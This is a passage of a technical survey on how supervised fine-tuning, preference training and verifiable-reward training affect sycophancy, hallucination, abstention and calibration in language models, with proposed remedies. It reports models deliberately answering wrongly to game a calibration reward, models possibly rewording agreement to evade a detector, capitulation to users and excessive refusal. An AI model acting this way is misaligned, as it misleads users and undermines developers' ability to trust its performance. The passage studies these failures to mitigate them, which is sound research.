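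A developer comparing two checkpoints should therefore include a neutral remark, a bare objection and a named wrong answer in the second turn. Grouping the results by firmness will show whether a lower rate reflects weaker influence or just greater confidence.

### Whether SFT passes on an effect of preference training

Yang and colleagues acknowledge an important objection to their conclusion. Preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data in these recipes, so a model that flatters after SFT may be imitating flattery that those models learned from preference training.

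The jump of 27 to 35 points in the ELEPHANT scores after SFT is easier to explain if the demonstrations came from models rather than people. SFT trains a model to reproduce the frequencies in its data, so a model that faithfully imitated people should flatter users about as often as they do. In the study that introduced ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human respondents did. But those respondents weren't writing as assistants, and hired writers instructed to be helpful might be more flattering.

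Yang and colleagues also scored the Stanford Human Preferences data, which consists of answers people wrote on Reddit. In every family, these answers activated the sycophancy direction less than the SFT or preference data did. If the direction partly measures warmth, this may only show that Reddit users write less warmly than assistants.

An experiment by Blank and colleagues comes closer to testing the mechanism. SFT on the preferred answers from OLMo 3's preference data raised capitulation a little under half as much as DPO did. Models wrote these answers, and few looked sycophantic, so imitating a model's ordinary answers can make another model capitulate more. The experiment doesn't show that the preference training of the models that wrote the answers was responsible. A further round of SFT on human-written answers might have had the same effect, but the researchers didn't test this.

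Text written by preference-trained models can't explain all of the sycophancy found before preference training. The base models that Perez and colleagues and Wei and colleagues tested date from 2022, before text from ChatGPT spread across the web. The instruction tuning that made PaLM agree with users more used FLAN, which is built from older benchmarks, so a preference-trained assistant is unlikely to have written much of it. Another possible cause, suggested by Wei and colleagues, is that instruction data doesn't teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions. A model that learns to do what users ask might then also agree with their opinions, whoever wrote the examples.

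Human-written demonstrations could separate these explanations, but no published study appears to have used them to test for sycophancy at each stage. The matched comparison of human and model answers suggested earlier for calibration would also work here if the answers came from a model that had been through preference training. If only the model's answers increased sycophancy, the new model would have learned it from them. If both sets increased it equally, learning to follow instructions would be the more likely cause.

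A cheaper experiment, with no human writers, would have the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3 answer the same prompts, then train a fresh copy of the base model on each set of answers. The checkpoints differ only in their preference training. DPO made Tülu 3 agree more with opinions but capitulate less, so if these tendencies are inherited through the answers, the copy trained on the DPO checkpoint's answers should also agree more and capitulate less than the other copy. A general effect of fine-tuning would be unlikely to produce that combination.

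The choice of base model matters in either experiment. Recent pretraining text contains many conversations with ChatGPT and similar assistants, and mid-training often adds more, so a current base model may already have learned some sycophancy from them. An older base model, or one whose developers have removed assistant conversations from its training text, would make it easier to isolate the effect of the training being tested.

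## False premises and admitting ignorance

A model may accept a false premise because it lacks the relevant fact or because it tends to agree with the user. Training can affect both causes, so a test has to distinguish between them.

### Pairing false questions with sound ones

Each question with a false premise needs a matching question that differs only in having a true premise. For example, "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" could be paired with "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for his work on the photoelectric effect?" A reply to the first question can correct the premise, accept it, or refuse to answer without saying what is wrong. The second should get an ordinary answer, so challenging its premise or refusing to answer is a mistake.

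Suppose three models each answer 100 such pairs.

| Model | False premise: corrects | Accepts | Refuses | Sound premise: answers | Challenges | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 25 | 5 | 94 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 60 | 45 | 5 | 50 |

Model A would rank first on a test with only false premises because it disputes nearly every premise. But over all 200 questions, it responds properly to only 105, compared with 164 for model B. Model C would also rank above model B on a test that counted only how often a model accepts false premises, although C mostly refuses to answer and rarely tells the user what is wrong.

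The last step is to ask for the fact directly in a separate conversation, for example "For what work did Einstein win the Nobel Prize?" Suppose model B accepted 25 false premises and gets 18 of the matching direct questions wrong. It probably lacked the fact in those 18 cases, so training it to contradict users more often wouldn't help. Only the other seven suggest that it accepted a premise it could have corrected. If acceptance rises after preference training, the direct questions will show whether the model lost knowledge or became less likely to use it.

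### Why imitation might teach a model to invent facts

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. Yoav Goldberg restated and extended the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). The argument applies to questions that a model must answer from memory, not to creative writing or tasks such as summarising a supplied text.

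Suppose a demonstration answers a question about an obscure medieval battle. If the model already has the fact from pretraining, imitating the answer teaches it to use what it knows. If it lacks the fact, it may memorise this one answer, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to give specific, confident answers with nothing to base them on. Leo Gao (2021) pointed out in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* that a human demonstrator may know more than the model.

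In reinforcement learning, invented answers should score badly on average, because they are usually wrong, so the model should learn to rely on its knowledge or abstain. But reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Goldberg therefore suggests some SFT on such answers first, then reinforcement learning with a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for wrong answers. According to The Decoder's report on the talk, Schulman similarly said that demonstrations can show a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit an error, and that reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so.

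By the same argument, training a model to imitate another assistant should also cause harm. The two models have learned different facts, so the imitating model may be trained to assert facts it hasn't learned and to abstain on questions it could answer. This matters more now than in 2023 because models generate most of the demonstrations in open training recipes.

Goldberg assumes that trainers can't tell which facts a model knows and that the scorer recognises invented answers, but neither assumption always holds. Trainers can estimate what a model knows by asking the base model each question several times. A program with an answer key can detect an invented answer, but a human rater without one may miss it, and raters and reward models tend to prefer confident wording.

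A commenter on Goldberg's post raised another objection. If fine-tuning updates the whole network, it might teach the model the missing fact, as pretraining does, and the model would then have a basis for asserting it.

### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it doesn't already know. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

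The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Performance on held-out questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model had learned only a few of the unknown facts. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to performance. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the unknown facts and answered other questions less well. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy on test questions fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

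Across all the runs, test accuracy was about 0.8 percentage points lower for every tenth of the training set that consisted of facts the base model had not known and learned in training, and about 0.7 points higher for every tenth that consisted of learned facts it had already known. The harm was greatest when the training set contained only unknown facts, with accuracy on facts that the base model had reliably known falling from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the fiftieth pass. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model new facts, but it can also make the model less accurate on facts it already knew.

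Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training set. For example, training on the locations of places could make a model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without relying on its knowledge, as Schulman and Goldberg had predicted.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later favoured a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a small Qwen2.5 model which countries a set of made-up places belonged to. In one version, they built the names from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the training simply taught the model to make things up, both versions should do similar harm.

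After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real facts had fallen by 10.3 points with the name-like places and by 2.1 points with the identifiers. Names that mixed the two caused intermediate losses. After a million new facts, the loss was 39 points with the name-like places and at most 4 with the identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar stored ones. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece.

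This is good evidence that interference causes most of the lost knowledge. It is weaker evidence against Schulman and Goldberg, who were mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer. Both studies measured how much fine-tuning damaged existing knowledge. A model might also learn to invent answers about random identifiers without doing the same for ordinary names.

The damage extends beyond artificial facts. SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples left the small Qwen model's accuracy on held-out facts 2.6 points below where it started. When Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from an earlier checkpoint's probabilities, accuracy rose by 3.1 points instead. RLHF normally includes a similar penalty, so part of any factual advantage it has over SFT could come from the penalty rather than the reward.

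### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked directly at questions the base model couldn't answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
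- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned at random, it used the phrase about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The first result supports the argument about imitation. The second shows that SFT can also teach a model to admit ignorance, provided the demonstrations match what that model knows. The third points to a problem with general-purpose demonstrations, because a writer who doesn't know which facts the model has learned can't put "I don't know" in the right places.

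Kang and colleagues then trained the model with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points, so answering was better whenever *p* was above zero. In the other, abstaining earned 0 points, so answering was better only when *p* was above 0.6. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained on the first version increasingly guessed, while the model trained on the second increasingly abstained.

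Either method can therefore produce either behaviour. Reinforcement learning has the practical advantage that Goldberg described, because the trainer applies one rule to every question without sorting them by what the model knows. But the trainer in this experiment had an answer key, which makes it closer to RLVR than to preference training.

A learned reward model may lack the facts needed to judge an answer. Kang and colleagues trained one on data in which every unfamiliar example was correct, and it then rated unfamiliar answers as correct whether or not they were. An assistant trained on its scores would earn rewards for making up claims about obscure topics.

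Gekhman and colleagues measured the downside of abstention by replacing the answers to the unknown questions in the half-unknown training set with "I don't know". The table shows their results, converted to shares of all test questions.

| Answers to unknown questions in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
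| Correct answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers and reduced the right ones by 6.7 percentage points, which is a rough measure of needless abstention. The model was far better than chance at choosing when to abstain: 62% of its remaining answers were right, compared with the 43% expected if it had abstained at random. With relabelling, the share of wrong answers also no longer rose between the early stopping point and 50 passes through the training data.

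A developer should compare any such training with a simple instruction. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes a prompt that tells the assistant to reply only "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. The prompt requires no training, but it depends on the model's ability to follow instructions, so it may not work on a base model.

Some newer work supports reinforcement learning for related behaviour. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used signals from a model's internal activity as the reward for reducing invented claims. For comparison, it also applied SFT to examples of corrections and retractions. In a test of both how often the model invented claims and how it handled them, SFT achieved less than a third of the reduction that reinforcement learning did. The researchers tested the SFT model with only one random seed, and the two methods received different information,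 so the size of the gap is uncertain.

These experiments show what each method can teach when the training signal is well designed. They do not show what a developer would get from ordinary demonstrations and raters, because they do not compare human-written chat demonstrations with human preferences. Gekhman and colleagues used no preference training, and Kang and colleagues took their rewards from an answer key.

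### InstructGPT's invented facts

InstructGPT's developers used both human demonstrations and human preferences, and their 2022 results are mixed. Labellers checked answers to customers' prompts for made-up information. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives the rates as 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT, the model trained with RLHF. InstructGPT's rate was thus more than twice the SFT model's.

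This comparison covered tasks such as summarisation, where the model shouldn't add anything to the text it receives. Goldberg expects SFT to work well on those tasks, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim about answering from memory, though another reader of Goldberg's post cited it as evidence against the argument. The result does show that training on human preferences can make a model invent more. The comparison is imperfect because InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model and the developers pooled the ratings across model sizes.

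TruthfulQA's questions are closer to the kind Goldberg had in mind, because the model receives no text to rely on. The developers ran the test with worked examples alone, and again with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Their published scores for the 175-billion-parameter models separate answers that are true and informative, true but uninformative, and false. True but uninformative answers usually amount to not answering.

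| Model | Examples only: false | True but uninformative | True and informative | With the instruction: false | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.6% | 3.3% | 25.1% | 56.2% | 19.6% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% | 14.8% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| RLHF | 24.5% | 0.3% | 75.2% | 5.6% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% | 39.0% | 29.5% | 31.5% |

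With the instruction, 85% of the SFT model's answers were truthful, but most of those avoided the question. The plain RLHF model gave fewer false answers and almost three times as many useful ones.

The version released as InstructGPT also included pretraining text in its reinforcement learning, and it followed the instruction less well. It gave false answers 39% of the time, compared with 15% for the SFT model. Whether RLHF made these models more truthful therefore depends on the version and the prompt. The questions also target common misconceptions. Labellers might recognise many of these as false, so they could reward correct answers here more reliably than on obscure facts.

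### Accepting the user's framing at each stage

Neither measure isolates false premises. The nearest comparison across training stages is in the appendix to the study by Yang and colleagues. It separately reports one part of the ELEPHANT score, which is how often a model judge rated a response as accepting the user's framing. The prompts were 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 3,777 statements that rest on an assumption.

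The table shows the percentage of coherent responses in which each checkpoint accepted the framing. "Preference" again means APO for SmolLM3 and DPO for the other two.

| Prompts | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 93.9 | 90.1 | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Reddit posts | SmolLM3 | 92.0 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 92.3 |
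| Reddit posts | OLMo 3 | 95.9 | 87.7 | 70.3 | 74.5 |
| Reddit posts | Tülu 3 | 89.0 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 91.7 |
| Statements | SmolLM3 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| Statements | OLMo 3 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Statements | Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

The base models already accepted the framing in 77% to 96% of their coherent responses, and SFT changed this by at most about eight points. The large rise in the overall ELEPHANT score after SFT therefore came from emotional validation and indirect advice, not from accepting premises. The base models' figures are less reliable than the others, because only 15% to 48% of their responses were coherent enough to count.

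Preference training lowered acceptance in five of the nine comparisons and raised it in four. The biggest change was in OLMo 3, where DPO lowered acceptance on the Reddit posts by 17 points. The same stage made OLMo 3 more likely to drop a correct answer when a user objected. That rise was only 3.3 points on SycEval but much larger in Blank and colleagues' test with bare objections. So a model can become better at challenging a user's account of events while becoming worse at defending its own answers. The final stage, RLVR for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, changed acceptance by at most about four points.

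People who responded to the same prompts accepted the framing in 63% of the advice requests and 65% of the Reddit posts. All but one of the checkpoints in the table accepted it much more often, and OLMo 3 after DPO came closest to the human rate, at 70% on the Reddit posts. Accepting a framing isn't always wrong, but the test doesn't pair false assumptions with true ones, so a model that challenged every user would get a perfect score.

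### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

RLVR creates a different problem from preference training. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. This is the first of Kang and colleagues' two reward rules in another form. Mathematical training problems also normally have a solution, because the checker needs one, so the model can rarely earn a reward for noticing that a problem is faulty.

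Preference training doesn't have this limitation in principle, since a rater can prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, but raters may not recognise that an answer is wrong. RLVR with a penalty for wrong answers and no penalty for abstaining would remove the incentive to guess, as Kang and colleagues' second rule did.

Tests of finished models suggest that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets covering false premises, unknown answers, missing details and outdated information. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) also reports weaker abstention after reinforcement learning.

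The 24% doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because "reasoning fine-tuning" can mean RLVR, SFT on reasoning that another model wrote, or both. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that four reasoning models trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning were more accurate on factual questions than their non-reasoning counterparts, while models trained with only one of the two methods were less accurate. But these models came from different developers and differed in much besides the training method. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model admits it when it doesn't know the answer.

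*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, yet often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In those cases, training a model to act on that distinction may help more than teaching it new facts.

Mathematics is useful for testing how models respond to false premises because a researcher can establish that a statement is false. *BrokenMath* (2025) asks models to prove theorems that another model has altered to be false but plausible. The researchers tried several ways to reduce false proofs, some of which helped, but none eliminated the problem.

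The developers of a more recent benchmark, BrokenArXiv, look each month for new papers that disprove a conjecture or contradict a prediction, then ask models to try to prove the refuted claim (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). A person checks each statement before it enters the test. Because the refutations are new, a model is less likely to have seen them in training and has to find the fault itself.

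A model judge sorts the responses into four groups: a claimed proof, a proof of a modified statement, an admission that the model couldn't finish, and a rejection of the claim. When a model admits it found no proof, it is honest about its limits, but the user doesn't learn that the statement is false, as they would from a rejection. A model that proves a modified statement without saying so could mislead a user who doesn't notice the change.

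A model that rejected every statement would get a perfect score on BrokenArXiv, because the test contains only false statements. To use it to compare training stages, a developer would need to add true statements of similar difficulty and test the SFT, preference-trained and RLVR checkpoints of one model on both sets. If proofs of false statements became more common only at the RLVR checkpoint, that would suggest RLVR was the cause. If the model rejected more true statements as well as more false ones, it would have become more prone to reject any statement without becoming better at telling true from false.

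## Choosing the training data and repairing a finished model

Once tests show at which stage a problem appears, a developer can change that stage or repair the finished model. Using new demonstrations requires repeating every later stage, and using new preference pairs or a new reward requires repeating preference training. Repairing a finished model takes less work, but some repairs change only the model's confidence scores, not its text.

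### Demonstrations in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

In the best-known remedy for sycophancy at the SFT stage, Wei and colleagues (2023) turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into claims, such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment". In each prompt, an invented user, often with impressive credentials, agreed or disagreed with the claim. The demonstration always gave the correct answer, so the model could not predict it from the user's opinion.

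The researchers first removed the users' opinions, asked each model about the claims alone, and discarded every claim it got wrong. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the training answers appear to agree or disagree with the user at random, and it may learn to guess. The 62-billion-parameter model trained with this filter was almost always right about false sums that the user endorsed, but it behaved erratically when trained without the filter.

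The training lasted only 1,000 steps and mixed five parts of the new data with one part of ordinary instruction data. Agreement with users' opinions fell by between 4.7% and 10.0%, although the new data contained no questions of opinion. The 8-billion-parameter model also agreed less often with opinions, but it began to accept every false sum that the user endorsed, a failure that the opinion test alone would not have revealed.

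Later tests suggest that the benefit depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), this kind of data cut a SmolLM model's sycophancy score from 0.24 to 0.01 on 100 true-or-false questions, but the training examples had the same format. *BrokenMath* reports that Qwen3-4B's sycophancy on false theorems fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%, even after training on data made specifically for mathematics. The model also solved more problems, with its share rising from 33.6% to 37.9%.

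Results also vary between models. After *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) applied the intervention to two sizes of Gemma 2, the 2-billion-parameter model sided with users on 49% of questions about language-processing research, and the 9-billion-parameter model on 99%. The lower figure may not show independence, since a model answering at random would also score about 50%.

The main risk of training against sycophancy is that the model will resist users who are right. Developers can test for this by collecting questions the model gets wrong, having the user suggest the correct answer, and counting how often the model accepts it. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes such a test on 1,000 questions per model. Three models trained with its method accepted between 65% and 80% of valid corrections. Developers should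 run this test before and after any training against sycophancy to see whether the model has become less likely to accept valid corrections.

### Screening preference pairs

Preference pairs need two separate checks, one on the answers and one on the models that wrote them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing pairs of answers by whether the user's claim is valid, what the subject is and how open the user is to disagreement, then reweighting the groups in which correction is needed. Suppose 100 pairs involve a false claim, the two answers in each pair differ in how far they agree with it, and raters chose the answer that agreed more in 60 pairs. Giving those 60 pairs a weight of two-thirds makes them count as much as the other 40.

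Weights from one dataset may not suit another. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 percentage points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The labels also contain errors, since the model that graded the answers matched human judgements on about 92% of test items. That is accurate enough to detect a gap of 20 points, but a gap of two or three remains uncertain.

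Reweighting may also teach the model less about clarity and completeness, if raters chose some of the agreeable answers for those qualities. Nobody has yet measured this drawback, or the benefit, by training a model on data reweighted in this way.

Blank and colleagues found that a student model can learn to capitulate from neutral pairs if the preferred writer capitulates more than the rejected one. As a second check, a developer can therefore measure each writer's capitulation rate and average the log ratio of the preferred writer's rate to the rejected writer's over all pairs. If writer X capitulates 20% of the time and writer Y 5%, a pair that prefers X contributes log 4, or 1.39, and a pair that prefers Y contributes −1.39. The average is zero if X is preferred in half the pairs and 0.55, a warning sign, if X is preferred in 70% of them.

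This average extrapolates from single pairs of writers to mixed data, so it is suitable for screening but not for forecasting. Balancing the writers may also remove some of the strongest examples of good answers being preferred to bad ones. If capitulation still rises after preference training, the screening did not detect the cause.

### Rewards that correct for confidence and agreement

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) offer two ways to stop a reward model from favouring confident wording. The first is to attach a high and a low confidence score to each answer in a preference pair, then retrain the reward model to favour high confidence on the preferred answer and low confidence on the rejected one.

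The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. They strip the stated confidence from an answer, score the rest as r̂, and compute

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(c - 0.5)$$

where *r̄* is a running average of recent rewards and *c* is the stated confidence. Suppose the average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.1 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 with high confidence and 0.9 with low.

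Neither method needs an answer key, so both can be used on ordinary chat data. But an answer that scores above average isn't necessarily correct. The formula is also linear in *c*, so a model does best by claiming complete certainty in any answer that usually scores above average. The model learns when to sound more or less confident, but not to say "70%" when it is right 70% of the time.

The results fit that limit. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 8B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary PPO and 0.046 with the adjusted reward, while accuracy stayed near 77%. AUROC was 0.58 in both cases. The stated confidence moved closer to the model's overall accuracy but was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

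Both methods reduced general helpfulness slightly. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, Llama scored 14.6 after ordinary PPO, 14.1 with the retrained reward model and 13.7 with the adjusted reward. Asking for confidence during PPO without correcting the reward worsened calibration, with an ECE of 0.222 on CommonsenseQA.

Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for agreement. On prompts where the user is wrong, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the notation used earlier, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

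$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

where each *m* is the average of *e*^{*r*/β} over the starting model's answers of that kind. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers scored 0.3 higher and β was 0.1, the ratio is *e*³, so λ is 0.3 and agreement stays at 40% instead of rising to 93%.

In the example with a few crude flatteries, the average rewards favoured correction, but the formula still produces a penalty of about 0.40 because it gives more weight to the high-scoring answers that training would amplify.

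The correction stops preference training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove sycophancy already present after SFT. It also requires a program that detects agreement during training. If the detector looks for phrases such as "you're right", the model may learn to agree in other words. It would be a sign of failure if the detector's score fell while human judges found as much sycophancy as before. Penalizing agreement with users who are right would teach the model to contradict them needlessly. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their exact penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

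### Rewards based on proper scoring rules

Where an answer key exists, a developer can use the squared penalty on stated confidence described earlier. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine it with a reward for correct answers:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

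$$p^2 - (c - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when *c* equals *p*. A model that is right 70% of the time therefore earns the most by saying so:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward when *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The first term, *p*², also rewards accuracy. An honest model receives an average reward of 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the reward gives it no incentive to choose the worse answer.

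Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with ordinary RLVR, the new reward lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other question sets, it lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still too high for users to take the model's stated confidence at face value.

The responses also became longer, averaging 249 tokens compared with 92, because the model reasoned about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip that reasoning, it used 113 tokens and had an ECE of 0.09. In a separate run on mathematics, a short round of SFT on examples of such reasoning improved calibration further but cut accuracy on unrelated tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

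Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a model can gain from answering wrongly on purpose if calibration counts for too much in the reward. If the squared penalty is doubled, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports it honestly earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In theory, giving up in this way is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

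Qwen2.5-3B learned to do roughly that on one question set. With the doubled penalty, its accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Accuracy fell almost to zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but barely changed on an easier set. When the penalty was the entire reward, accuracy fell almost to zero on every set. Developers can check for this by looking for answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and for accuracy losses concentrated on hard questions.

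Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and models trained on them tended to err toward underconfidence. Other successors focus on the confidence estimate itself. In *RL-ARC* (2026), the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training examples whose confidence values reflect how often a base model solved each question over several attempts. All of these methods need answers that a program can check, so they are hard to apply to advice or essays.

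### Rescaling a finished model's probabilities

Temperature scaling is the natural repair to try first because it takes the least work. It needs only a set of labelled questions, and it doesn't change which token is most likely, so accuracy stays the same.

A single temperature doesn't suit every question, as the OLMo 2 results showed. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) add a small network that uses the model's internal activity to predict a temperature for each token. They train it on general instruction data. The target is the model's top token when that token is correct and an even spread over the whole vocabulary when it is wrong, which teaches the network to lower confidence in the second case.

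| Llama-2-7b-Chat | ECE before | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

The single temperature did poorly here partly because Xie, Chen and colleagues fitted it to all the tokens in ordinary answers, and few of those tokens convey factual information. Fitting it to questions like those in the test would probably have helped. The adaptive method can make a model underconfident, as it did with Qwen-7b-Chat on TriviaQA.

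### Averaging weights

A developer who has the weights of both the base model and the finished assistant can mix them without further training. In the simplest version, each weight is

$$\theta = (1-s)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + s\,\theta_{\text{assistant}}$$

where *s* is the assistant's share. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mostly use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 12B. ECE and accuracy come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last two columns measure how often the model follows exact instructions and how well it avoids toxic content, with higher scores better in both.

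| Assistant's share | ECE | Accuracy | Instruction following | Toxicity safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.024 | 42.4% | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.265 | 44.1% | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.352 | 43.2% | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.430 | 41.4% | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (assistant) | 0.533 | 39.8% | 77.1% | 86.4 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that an even mix of the base model and the assistant halves ECE and is more accurate than either model. But the mix follows instructions far less often than the assistant, and its safety score is no better than the base model's. Even when the assistant's share is 0.9, which leaves instruction following almost intact, the safety score drops by 28 points and ECE falls only to 0.430.

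Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk because the base model is already public, but a developer whose users now have the safer assistant would be giving them a less safe one. Merging makes more sense for a research tool or a classifier than for a public chatbot, unless the developer repeats the safety training afterwards. Its effect on sycophancy is also uncertain, since base models can be sycophantic.

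### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues instead trained the finished models a little further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. This cut ECE on similar questions from 14–20% to 2–7%. They also tested the models on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

| Model | Similar questions: before | After fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature scaling | After fine-tuning |
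|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

The version in the table is ordinary SFT on correct answer letters, with no special calibration term despite its name. By the cross-entropy argument, this should work on questions of this kind. The later finding that SFT repaired Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning is consistent with this. On ARC-Challenge, however, temperature scaling did as well or better for two of the four models, without changing any weights.

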